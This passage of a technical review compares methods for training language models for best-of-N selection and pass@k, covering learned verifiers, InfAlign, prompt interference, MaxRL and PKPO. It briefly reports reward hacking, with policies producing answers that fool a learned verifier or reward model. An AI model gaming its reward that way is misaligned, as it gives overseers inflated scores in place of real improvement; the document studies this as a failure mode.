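The verifier is a weak selector. At least one of the base model's 32 answers is correct on 60% of the problems, but the verifier chooses a correct one on only 26.8%. Chow and colleagues found that training with the verifier used at test time was critical. Models they trained with true correctness as the selector improved on the base model when the learned verifier chose among their answers, but by substantially less than the model trained with that verifier. Likewise, training with the learned verifier didn't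 significantly improve pass@N.

Training raised best-of-32 accuracy by four points, from 26.8% to 30.8%, but this is weak evidence that the model adapted to selection. Accuracy without selection also rose by four points, from 22% to 26%, so choosing among 32 answers adds 4.8 points both before and after training.

The comparison with ordinary training on the learned verifier is also uneven, because that baseline received only the verifier's scores, while the selection-aware method used the verifier to choose the winner and rewarded it using the true answer. The baseline did badly, probably because of reward hacking. Fine-tuning on the base model's best-of-16 answers is a fairer comparison, and it improved best-of-N accuracy by less than the selection-aware method did.

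The pass@32 result, which comes from training with 32 samples per prompt, seems to depend on the settings. In a comparison that used 16 samples, the same method reached only 58%, and the two versions built on the closed form reached 60%, no better than the base model's figure in the main experiment. With 32 samples, the closed-form versions did worse than the general method, which the team attributes to unstable training. The broad pattern still carried over to Gemma 9B and to two mathematics benchmarks not used in training.

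### Temperature, N and an imperfect verifier

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied but on average worse. Whether that is a good trade depends on N and on the selector. Chow and colleagues measured this on MATH before any selection-aware training. With a perfect selector, the results closely fitted

$$\text{pass@}N \approx \exp\big(a(T)\, N^{b(T)}\big),$$

where a and b depend only on the temperature T. The best temperature rose with N. This makes sense because a perfect selector discards bad answers at no cost, so more draws leave more room for unusual attempts.

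With the learned verifier, lower temperatures were generally better. At very low temperatures, accuracy rose with N. At higher temperatures, it could fall as N grew, and it fell faster as the temperature increased. More draws at a high temperature produce more bad answers, and the verifier gives some of them the top score. Accuracy was best at moderate N. The problem was smaller with a larger policy and verifier, both Gemma 9B.

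The best settings also varied by problem. Low temperatures worked well on easy problems for any N, while hard problems needed a high temperature and many samples. A developer who picks one setting for all requests has to compromise, which is part of the team's argument for changing the model instead.

The results at different temperatures are better evidence of adaptation than the headline result. The model trained with the learned verifier at a temperature of 1 beat the base model at temperatures of 0.1, 1 and 1.5, and it lost less accuracy at high temperatures. One would expect this if training had made answers that fool the verifier less common.

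### InfAlign: change the reward and keep RLHF

Chow and colleagues' reinforcement learning method needs a true reward during training. Mathematics provides one, but in open-ended conversation usually only a reward model is available. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model alone and aims for a high win rate after selection, with the usual KL penalty. The trained policy and the base policy each produce N answers, the reward model picks the best from each set, and the win rate is how often the trained policy's pick beats the base policy's.

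They prove that, for any procedure applied at inference, some transformed reward makes ordinary RLHF solve this problem. In general that reward depends on the optimal policy itself, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Best-of-N is much easier because it depends only on ranks. The method, InfAlign-CTRL, has three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward. Draw 100 answers per prompt from the base policy and replace each score with its quantile u, the share of those answers that it beats.
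2. Transform the quantile with a function Φ(u) suited to the inference procedure.
3. Run standard KL-regularised RLHF with Φ(u) as the reward.

For Best-of-N, the optimal transformation satisfies

$$\Phi(u) = -N^2 \int_u^1 F(v)^{N-1}\, v^{N-1}\, dv,$$

where F(v) is the share of the trained policy's answers with quantile v or less. The formula has a simple interpretation. The density of the opponent's best answer is Nv^(N−1), and F(v)^(N−1) is the probability that the policy's other N − 1 answers all fail to beat it. Apart from a constant, Φ(u) is therefore N times the probability that this answer wins a contest that the rest of its set would have lost. That is the expected improvement from max@k, with a win over the opponent as the reward.

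Since F depends on the policy and the policy depends on Φ, the team solves for both by iteration. If F starts at the base policy, where F(v) = v, the first step gives a function proportional to u^(2N−1), plus a constant. In simulations, e^(10u) was almost as good as the exact solution for N = 4. In the experiments, e^(5u) did better for N = 2. The table shows how far an answer's reward has risen from the lowest value to the highest:

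| Quantile | No selection (u) | First step, N = 2 (u³) | e^(5u) | First step, N = 4 (u⁷) | e^(10u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 13% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 42% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 48% | 37% |

With e^(10u), improvements within the top tenth account for more than 60% of the available reward. BOND's logarithm and the untransformed quantile, which both suit generating a single answer, were clearly suboptimal in the Best-of-4 simulations.

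A steep transformation also magnifies calibration errors. With 100 draws, the estimated quantile of an answer at the 90th percentile has a standard error of 0.03, and an error of that size changes e^(10u) by about a third.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2 S, an older Google model, using Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries. They compared it with standard RLHF on the raw reward, BOND, BoNBoN and IPO, which optimises win rate directly. At a given KL divergence, InfAlign's Best-of-4 win rate exceeded that of the best baseline by up to 3 percentage points on helpfulness and up to 8 on summarisation. Both exponential transformations also beat the baselines at N = 2 and N = 32, so a developer doesn't need to know N exactly.

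Some of the benefit comes from calibration alone. Without any transformation, the calibrated reward gave better single-answer win rates than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarisation. The raw scores were not comparable across prompts, and converting them to quantiles fixes that.

The same framework can prepare a model for an attacker who repeats a harmful request until the model gives a harmful answer. The attacker effectively receives the worst of N answers, so the reward should be steepest among the worst answers, as with −e^(−10u). Training with this kind of reward raised the worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness by up to 5 points.

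Balashankar and colleagues criticise Chow and colleagues for focusing on 0/1 rewards and for leaving the KL penalty out of their objective, which allows the optimal policy to drift arbitrarily far from the base policy. The criticism about KL applies less to the experiments than to the objective, because the experiments did penalise KL divergence, although from a slowly moving copy of the policy.

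InfAlign's theory uses the same reward model to select answers and to determine which answer wins, so nothing in the objective discourages answers that the reward model scores too highly. Sriraman and Block note that Best-of-N remains vulnerable to reward hacking even when the goal is win rate. Chow and colleagues' objective can correct the selector's errors only if a more reliable reward is available during training.

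*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason to treat choosing answers and training the policy as separate roles for a reward model. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for Best-of-N, but in RLHF it can do worse than a less accurate one.

### How much of the evidence concerns human preferences

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to InfAlign on preference tasks. It covers users with conflicting tastes who each use a different reward to select from the same model's outputs.

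In the simplest example, an answer is a number between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 minus the answer's squared distance from 0, and the other's is 1 minus its squared distance from 1. Training on the average reward produces a model that always answers 0.5, so each user's reward is 0.75 no matter how many samples they draw. The best policy for Best-of-2 samples answers uniformly between 0 and 1. Each user's average reward under this policy is 0.67 for a single answer, but 0.83 when they choose the better of two.

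Their training method keeps GRPO and replaces each answer's reward with

$$-\int_{r(y)}^{r_{\max}} N\, C(s)^{N-1}\, ds,$$

where C(s) is the share of the policy's answers that score s or less. Apart from a constant, this is N times the expected improvement, so with a single reward model the method is max@k training on preference scores. It estimates C from eight answers per prompt. This introduces some bias, but N can then exceed the number of answers drawn, which the unbiased estimators don't allow.

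Takakura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model for Best-of-4, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting models achieved a better trade-off between the two than models with standard training, but only with selection, as expected for models that hedge between two goals. The target KL divergence was only 0.1 nats, about half that of Best-of-2, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger optimisation. It also doesn't show how much max@k would help with a single reward, because much of the benefit may come from optimising for two conflicting ones.

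Both preference studies used larger reward models instead of people to judge the answers, and these may make the same errors as the smaller ones used in training. InfAlign's larger reward models matched human labels about 77% of the time, which is about as often as people agree with one another. Even so, a 3-point gain measured this way is weaker evidence of improvement than the same gain measured with a reliable check.

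Most research on max@k doesn't address preferences. In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) define max@k for rewards that may reflect learned human preferences, but they evaluate their method only on mathematics. Takashiro and colleagues test language models only on five mathematics benchmarks. Tang and colleagues explicitly leave out selection by a reward model. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) states the problem for any measure of a set's usefulness but then considers only pass@k. The case for max@k as a way to satisfy human preferences therefore rests mainly on theory and on two studies that used reward models in place of people.

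## View four: train for the single answer

The fourth view is that developers should keep the ordinary objective, the expected reward of one answer, and treat any later selection as a bonus. Training for selection helps only if someone later draws several answers and can choose well among them. A person who asks a chatbot for travel advice normally sees one reply, and no unit test can check it.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give practical reasons to protect pass@1. Many services have tight limits on delay and cost, some prompts have no reliable verifier, and even a system that can retry needs a dependable first answer. They give no figures for how common these conditions are. But the lack of a verifier is hard to work around, because picking at random from eight answers is no better than drawing one. Generating one answer also costs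 less than generating several.

Training for one answer can also help people who draw several. On any one prompt, pass@k rises whenever the success rate p does, so the two goals never conflict. For example, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 raises pass@8 from 0.57 to 0.83. Barakat and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Yu questions pass@k as a training objective on these grounds and would keep it only as a measurement.

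### How pass@k training weights prompts

Conflicts can arise because training covers thousands of prompts with one set of weights. Write J₁ for pass@1 and J_k for pass@k, both averaged over prompts. Pass@k training multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by the factor derived earlier for right-or-wrong rewards:

$$\nabla J_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[w_k(p_x)\, \nabla p_x\big], \qquad w_k(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

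Ordinary training gives every prompt a weight of 1. Training for pass@8 gives a weight of 5.6 to a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, and a weight below 0.000001 to one that it solves 90% of the time. The weight drops below 1 when the success rate rises above about 26%. If the model's success rate on a prompt falls from 90% to 80%, a user who sees one answer loses ten percentage points of accuracy, while pass@8 falls by less than 0.0003 percentage points.

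Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, work out where this weighting leads when training includes a KL penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy for pass@k is also the best policy for a single answer if each prompt has its own penalty,

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*_x)^{k-1}},$$

where p* is the prompt's success rate under that best policy. Easy prompts get a heavy penalty and stay close to the base policy. Solving their equation for p* with β = 0.5 gives these success rates:

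| Base policy | Best policy for one answer | Best policy for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 20% |
| 5% | 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 88% | 52% |

Pass@8 training helps a lot on the hardest prompt and misses nearly all of the available gain on the middling one, but no prompt ends up worse than it started. This calculation lets the policy adjust each prompt separately, so it shows that pass@k training can miss improvements in pass@1. Pass@1 can fall below its starting value only if training on one prompt makes the policy worse on another.

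### Prompt interference

Barakat and colleagues call this damage negative prompt interference. They measure it with the inner product of two prompts' gradients, ∇p_x · ∇p_x′. If this is negative, a small update that makes the model better at x makes it worse at x′. Averaging over all the prompts x′ gives the agreement score of x,

$$a(x) = \nabla p_x \cdot \nabla J_1.$$

If a prompt has a negative score, a small update in its own direction improves the model's performance on that prompt but lowers average single-answer accuracy.

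To see whether a pass@k update lowers pass@1, take the inner product of the two gradients:

$$\nabla J_k \cdot \nabla J_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[w_k(p_x)\,a(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x[w_k(p_x)]\;\|\nabla J_1\|^2 + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(w_k(p_x),\, a(x)\big).$$

The second step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that the average agreement score is ‖∇J₁‖². The first term on the right can't be negative, so the gradients conflict only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. This happens when the hard prompts, which have the largest weights, tend to have negative agreement scores. If no prompt has a negative score, the gradients don't conflict for any k.

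Their appendix gives a two-prompt example. The model must choose between two actions, the first correct for an easy prompt and the second for a hard one. It barely distinguishes the prompts, so making an action more likely on one tends to make it more likely on both. The success rates start at about 0.86 on the easy prompt and 0.10 on the hard one. Pass@10 gives the easy prompt a weight of 0.0000002 and the hard one a weight of 3.9. After one large update, the success rates are about 0.72 and 0.21. Averaged over the two prompts, pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.46 and pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

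Barakat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems and kept the problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. For the larger model, that left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones. The average agreement score was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. For the smaller model, 29 hard problems out of 656 were enough to move the average from +0.030 to −0.274. These are stress tests because they leave out problems of medium difficulty and use gradients from only the final hidden layer.

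Their training experiment is closer to normal practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for pass@8 in five runs, adjusting a small set of added weights. They tested it on 500 problems it had not trained on.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
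| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The 2.4-point loss in pass@1 and the 1.65-point gain in pass@8 each have a 95% margin of error of about half a point. If every request counts equally, the trade is worthwhile only if about 59% or more of requests get eight answers and a perfect verifier. However, the table compares the trained model with its starting point, and the experiment has no matching run trained for pass@1. The experiment also covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k, as Barakat and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the conflict depends on the policy at a given moment, so pass@1 may recover later in training.

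Pass@k training also doesn't worsen every form of interference. In the paper's coding tests, 5.6% of prompt pairs interfered negatively for one combination of model and benchmark, and 23.3% did for another. But in nine of the ten strongest conflicts listed, the model already solved both problems at least two thirds of the time. Pass@k weighting reduces the influence of such pairs.

### When every sample fails

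A large weight on a hard prompt helps only if the prompt produces a gradient. If every sampled answer fails, the model learns nothing from the prompt under ordinary training. PKPO's weights are also zero, because no group of k answers contains a success. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 99.2% of batches of eight answers contain no correct answer, whichever objective the developer chose.

Such prompts are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a large mathematics training set, even with 32 attempts at each. They then collected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and trained the model on them using PKPO's pass@k weights. Raising k lowered both the average reward and the share of problems that the model could solve within eight attempts.

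Qu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the missing signal and partly to pass@k giving failed answers some of the credit when another answer in the batch succeeds, which narrows the gap between right and wrong answers. But the gap narrows only for some values of k. With one correct answer out of eight, the formula they used gives a gap that widens from 0.125 at k = 1 to 0.286 at k = 4, then falls to zero at k = 8. At k = 8 every answer has the same weight, so subtracting the batch mean leaves no gradient. Qu and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt and mention k = 8 as an example of a high value, so some of the decline may come from using the estimator at its limit. Walder and Karkhanis, who drew 16 answers and used a different baseline, report that pass@k training made progress on a set of puzzles where ordinary training stalled.

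Qu and colleagues' method keeps the single-answer objective but changes how the model finds solutions. For half of the training prompts, it supplies the opening of a human-written solution and lets the model finish. Without these openings, the trained model solved 15.5% of the hard training problems on a single attempt and 42.5% within 16 attempts, compared with 13.6% and 32.9% after ordinary training on the same problems. On HMMT 2025, a separate mathematics competition, single-answer accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary training. This is good evidence for the fourth view because better exploration raised both pass@1 and pass@16 without a change of objective.

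### What single-answer training can lose

A model trained on the ordinary objective may solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. The proposed explanation is that the model can stop producing correct answers to these problems before training has sampled and reinforced them often enough.

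*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) describes a theoretical setting where some loss is unavoidable because the policy applies the same mixture of strategies to every prompt. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of prompts, strategy B solves the other 20%, and the policy uses each half the time. Pass@1 is then 0.50 and pass@8 is 0.996. Ordinary training shifts the policy towards A because A succeeds more often. Once the policy uses A 95% of the time, pass@1 has risen to 0.77 but pass@8 has fallen to 0.87.

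Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain prompts, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt. The result fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt. A real model also reads the prompt before it chooses a strategy, so it can improve on both A's and B's problems to the extent that it can tell them apart. Liu also shows that if each prompt had its own policy, exact gradient training for pass@1 would never lower pass@k, so the conflict again comes from shared weights.

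### Lowering k and mixing objectives

A developer can change objectives partway through training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. Compared with a model trained with k = 1 throughout, the final model had higher pass@k at every larger k they measured, with no loss in pass@1. In this schedule, training for pass@k helps the model find solutions that later training makes reliable. They show only one schedule, so it is unclear how much the timing of the switch matters. The result partly supports the fourth view, since the last stage of training is for the single answer.

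Another option is to train on J₁ + λJ_k. Every prompt then has a weight of 1 + λw_k, so easy prompts keep at least the weight they have in ordinary training. The inner product of the mixed gradient with ∇J₁ is

$$\|\nabla J_1\|^2 + \lambda\, \nabla J_k \cdot \nabla J_1,$$

which stays positive if λ is small enough. At the cosine of −0.25 in the last row of Barakat and colleagues' table, the pass@8 part of the update could be about four times as long as the pass@1 part before a small step lowered pass@1. Barakat and colleagues suggest multi-objective updates, along with capping the weights or discounting prompts that interfere, but they tested none of these.

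Matrenok and colleagues turn their result about penalties into a training method, KAPPO. It estimates each prompt's success rate once, from the base policy's answers, and then runs an existing single-answer method with the adjusted penalty or an equivalent change to the reward. They report that KAPPO matches a method that trains on groups of answers, with a fraction of the compute. If so, k is better seen as a setting for how much effort goes to hard prompts, and a developer can choose it without redesigning the training algorithm.

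### Maximum likelihood: all values of k at once

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a single k. Ordinary supervised learning maximises the log of the probability of the right answer, and they apply the same principle to p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. The logarithm has the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

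Differentiating each term and using ∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Pass@1 counts fully, pass@2 half, pass@3 a third, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The middle expression is a geometric series that sums to ∇p/p, so each prompt's gradient is weighted by 1/p.

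The estimator is simple. Draw N answers, and average ∇log π over the K correct ones instead of dividing their sum by N. A correct answer's ∇log π equals ∇p/p on average, and the batch contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\, \nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

In ordinary training, extra samples only make the gradient less noisy. Here they also add terms to the objective. The practical version, MaxRL, subtracts the batch mean from each reward and then divides by that mean, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Because it skips prompts with no correct answer, its sum stops at N − 1. The table shows the weights that the different objectives give a prompt, with the GRPO column for large groups:

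| Success rate | Ordinary training | GRPO | Pass@8 | Likelihood series, first 8 terms | Full likelihood (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The eight-term series favours hard prompts about as strongly as pass@8 does, but it still gives some weight to easy ones. GRPO's weight rises again for very easy prompts, and Tajwar and colleagues suspect this contributes to its decline in pass@k.

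Maximising log p is also linked to Best-of-N distillation. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that log p equals the negative of the forward KL divergence from the policy's correct answers to the policy. Maximising it is like fine-tuning on winners, except that the developer draws new winners from the current policy at every step. *RL2ML* (2026) builds other objectives between ordinary reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood, each with an estimator that matches it exactly.

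Tajwar and colleagues report strong results for MaxRL against ordinary methods. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per prompt beat RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method, with 128 samples. With 16 samples, it also beat GRPO with 128. On school mathematics, a 360-million-parameter model trained with GRPO or RLOO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook both after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak, with much less damage to pass@k.

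They also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's, and its pass@k exceeded that of both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs. With a perfect verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k. These larger runs mainly compare MaxRL with GRPO, not with a method that trains for pass@k.

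MaxRL doesn't remove the risk of interference. In Barakat and colleagues' two-prompt example, weighting each prompt by 1/p would still make the first small update lower pass@1, because the hard prompt would count almost nine times as much as the easy one. MaxRL also provides no training signal on a prompt with no correct samples. It works only with right-or-wrong rewards, so it can't yet be used for the open-ended requests where a good single answer matters most.

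## Does max@k training gain more than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Much of the case for max@k training rests on the finding that ordinary RLVR makes a model more reliable on the first attempt but can leave it solving fewer problems than the base model when each gets hundreds of attempts. Max@k training could improve on this by helping the model solve problems that the base model can't, or it could only preserve abilities that ordinary training would have damaged. To tell these apart, we need results for the base model as well as for ordinary training.

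### How much ordinary training loses

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. In the mathematics tests, which used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

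A base model could get some of these extra points by guessing final answers, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics questions. The base model got 25 of these questions right at least once, including 24 with valid reasoning in at least one correct answer. The trained model also got 25 right, including 23 with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base models' advantage.

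The size of the loss varies a lot between studies. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their own method, which still used standard GRPO, raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Max@k training doesn't use a teacher's solutions, so the two methods aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that large-k performance can rise a lot without a new objective.

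Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, found no loss at all up to k = 32. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on 1,506 problems from five mathematics benchmarks:

| Pass@k (%) | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.2 | 38.6 | 47.4 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
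| Gibbs-Gap (GGPO) | 46.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 73.9 |

From k = 4 onwards, GRPO's lead over the base model shrinks by about 3.6 points each time k doubles. If that trend continued, the base model would catch up near k = 128, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues saw. This is a rough extrapolation from a single training run with answers of at most 2,048 tokens, but the two results may describe the same kind of curve over different ranges of k. For a developer who plans to draw 16 or 32 answers, it matters more that GRPO is still well ahead of the base model at those values of k.

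GGPO, Zhang and Zhang's method, also trains for a good single answer. It beats GRPO by about 4 points at k = 1 and 4.5 at k = 32. When its KL penalty is weak, GGPO gives the most weight to a correct answer when it is the only one in its group, so it favours hard problems much as MaxRL does. A better single-answer method may therefore achieve some of the gains that max@k training makes over GRPO.

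### PKPO on familiar tasks and on hard puzzles

The results most favourable to max@k come from Walder and Karkhanis, who presented PKPO as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2025. They drew 16 answers per prompt and trained with several values of k, where k = 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated each run three times. For mathematics, they trained and tested on separate parts of the MATH benchmark. For programming, they trained on MBPP, with the share of tests passed as the reward, and tested on HumanEval. The third task was an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

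| Test and model | Pass@1, trained with k = 1 | Pass@1, k = 8 | Pass@16, k = 1 | Pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma2-9B | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| MATH, Llama3.1-8B | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| HumanEval, Gemma2-9B | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| HumanEval, Llama3.1-8B | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Gemma2-9B | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Llama3.1-8B | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

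On mathematics and programming, training with k = 8 lowers pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raises pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. With a perfect verifier, the gain outweighs the loss once 15% to 37% of requests get 16 answers, depending on the model and the task. Barakat and colleagues found a much less favorable trade-off. Smaller values of k reduce both the gain and the loss. On MATH, Gemma2-9B trained with k = 2 gets about half the gain in pass@16 with half the loss in pass@1.

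More randomness alone doesn't produce these gains. Walder and Karkhanis also tried ordinary training with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy is, and reported results for the best of several bonus sizes. On MATH with Gemma2-9B, the bonus lowered pass@1 almost as much as training with k = 8 did, but it raised pass@16 by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.8 for k = 8.

The choice of estimator also matters. Tang and colleagues' estimator, which treats the whole batch as one group, directly targets pass@16 here. It reached 44.8%, compared with 48.4% for PKPO with k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the difference to noise.

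The large gaps in their tables are still credible, but small differences deserve little weight. On HumanEval, the Llama model trained with k = 4 gains 0.3 points between pass@4 and pass@8, then 2.7 points between pass@8 and pass@16. That is impossible for one model measured on one set of samples, because each extra attempt helps less than the one before, so the last eight could add at most 0.7 points. The columns must come from different samples or different checkpoints.

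On the ARC puzzles, max@k training also makes single answers much more accurate. With k = 1, Gemma2-9B had solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once when progress stopped. With k = 8, it solved 84%. Walder and Karkhanis plausibly attribute this to better exploration, but their runs don't isolate the cause. When answers are scored only as right or wrong and nearly every puzzle is hard, pass@8 gives nearly every puzzle about seven or eight times its ordinary weight. At the start of training, this is close to ordinary training with a larger step. The objectives differ more once the model solves some puzzles reliably, because pass@8 then shifts weight to the rest. The k = 1 runs also used a different baseline. A run with k = 1 and a higher learning rate would have helped separate these explanations, but the ARC results don't include one.

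### Gains over the base model and losses avoided

Walder and Karkhanis give no scores for the untrained models in these comparisons, so we can't tell how much of PKPO's advantage is new ability. Bagirov and colleagues report scores for their base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They measured max@128 on five sets of programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward.

| Max@128 | Base model | PKPO's leave-one-out estimator | Same objective, mean-centred | Their off-policy method |
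|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.710 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.718 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.598 | 0.530 | 0.579 | 0.616 |
| LiveBench | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| CodeForces | 0.226 | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.255 |
| MBPP | 0.619 | 0.484 | 0.673 | 0.710 |

Their largest gain over the best rival method is 3.7 points, on MBPP. Their average advantage over PKPO's estimator is 9.8 points, but 6.1 of those are points that PKPO's estimator lost relative to the base model. The other 3.7 are an improvement on the base model, and half of that improvement comes from MBPP. The base model passes just 6% of MBPP problems on the first attempt, which is strangely low for basic Python exercises. The team had converted the MBPP tests to a different input and output format, so some of the gain may come from learning that format.

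On CodeContests, GRPO lowered pass@128 from the base model's 54.1% to 51.6%, while the max@k method raised it to 55.3%. Here too, the 3.7-point gap between the two trained models is partly an avoided loss (2.5 points) and partly a gain over the base model (1.2 points).

The main comparison contains no ordinary reinforcement learning. Those results are in an appendix, and they are surprisingly good:

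| Training | LiveCodeBench, max@1 | LiveCodeBench, max@128 | CodeContests, max@1 | CodeContests, max@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one epoch, on-policy | 0.339 | 0.586 | 0.397 | 0.688 |
| Ordinary, one epoch, three updates per batch | 0.343 | 0.608 | 0.401 | 0.701 |
| Ordinary, four epochs, three updates per batch | 0.347 | 0.627 | 0.404 | 0.703 |
| Off-policy max@k, one epoch, three updates per batch | 0.338 | 0.616 | 0.370 | 0.718 |

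With the same number of updates and epochs (passes through the training problems), the max@k method beats ordinary training at max@128 by 0.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.7 on CodeContests, but trails it at max@1 by 0.5 and 3.1 points, respectively. Ordinary training overtakes the max@k method on LiveCodeBench after four epochs, but that is four times as much training, and Bagirov and colleagues report four-epoch results only for ordinary training. On CodeContests, ordinary training never regains the base model's 0.710.

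Reusing each batch for three updates raised ordinary training's max@128 on LiveCodeBench by 2.2 points, more than switching to max@k did. With those settings, ordinary training also beat every rival max@k method on LiveCodeBench and roughly matched the best of them on CodeContests. At this scale, the objective seems to matter less than the details of training.

PKPO's estimator fell below the base model on all five benchmarks, although it had done very well for Walder and Karkhanis. One possible reason for the poor results is that its advantages are never negative. Bagirov and colleagues' mean-centred version has the same objective and did better on every benchmark.

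The comparison may also contain an error. Bagirov and colleagues' printed formula for PKPO's baseline doesn't match their definition of that baseline. With four answers and k = 2, the formula divides the sum of the other three rewards by four instead of three. In the current version of their paper, Walder and Karkhanis thank a reader for correcting errors in their equations for the same calculation. If Bagirov and colleagues' code followed the printed formula, the baseline was too small. The gradient would still be right on average, but noisier than PKPO's should be.

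### What centring adds

Takashiro and colleagues tested centring more directly by training the same models with PKPO and with its centred counterpart, MaxPO. They used k = 2 and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks, with 1,024 samples per problem. MaxPO's pass@256 was 5.2% higher than PKPO's on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The 77.4% cut in estimated gradient variance was measured on the Llama model, which had the smaller gain in pass@256, and the paper reports no such measurement for Qwen. So the evidence that lower variance caused the better scores is only suggestive.

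PKPO and MaxPO optimise the same objective, so the gap between them measures the value of a better estimator. The comparison with GRPO is more informative about the objective. GRPO was competitive at very small k, but MaxPO outperformed it at moderate and large k.

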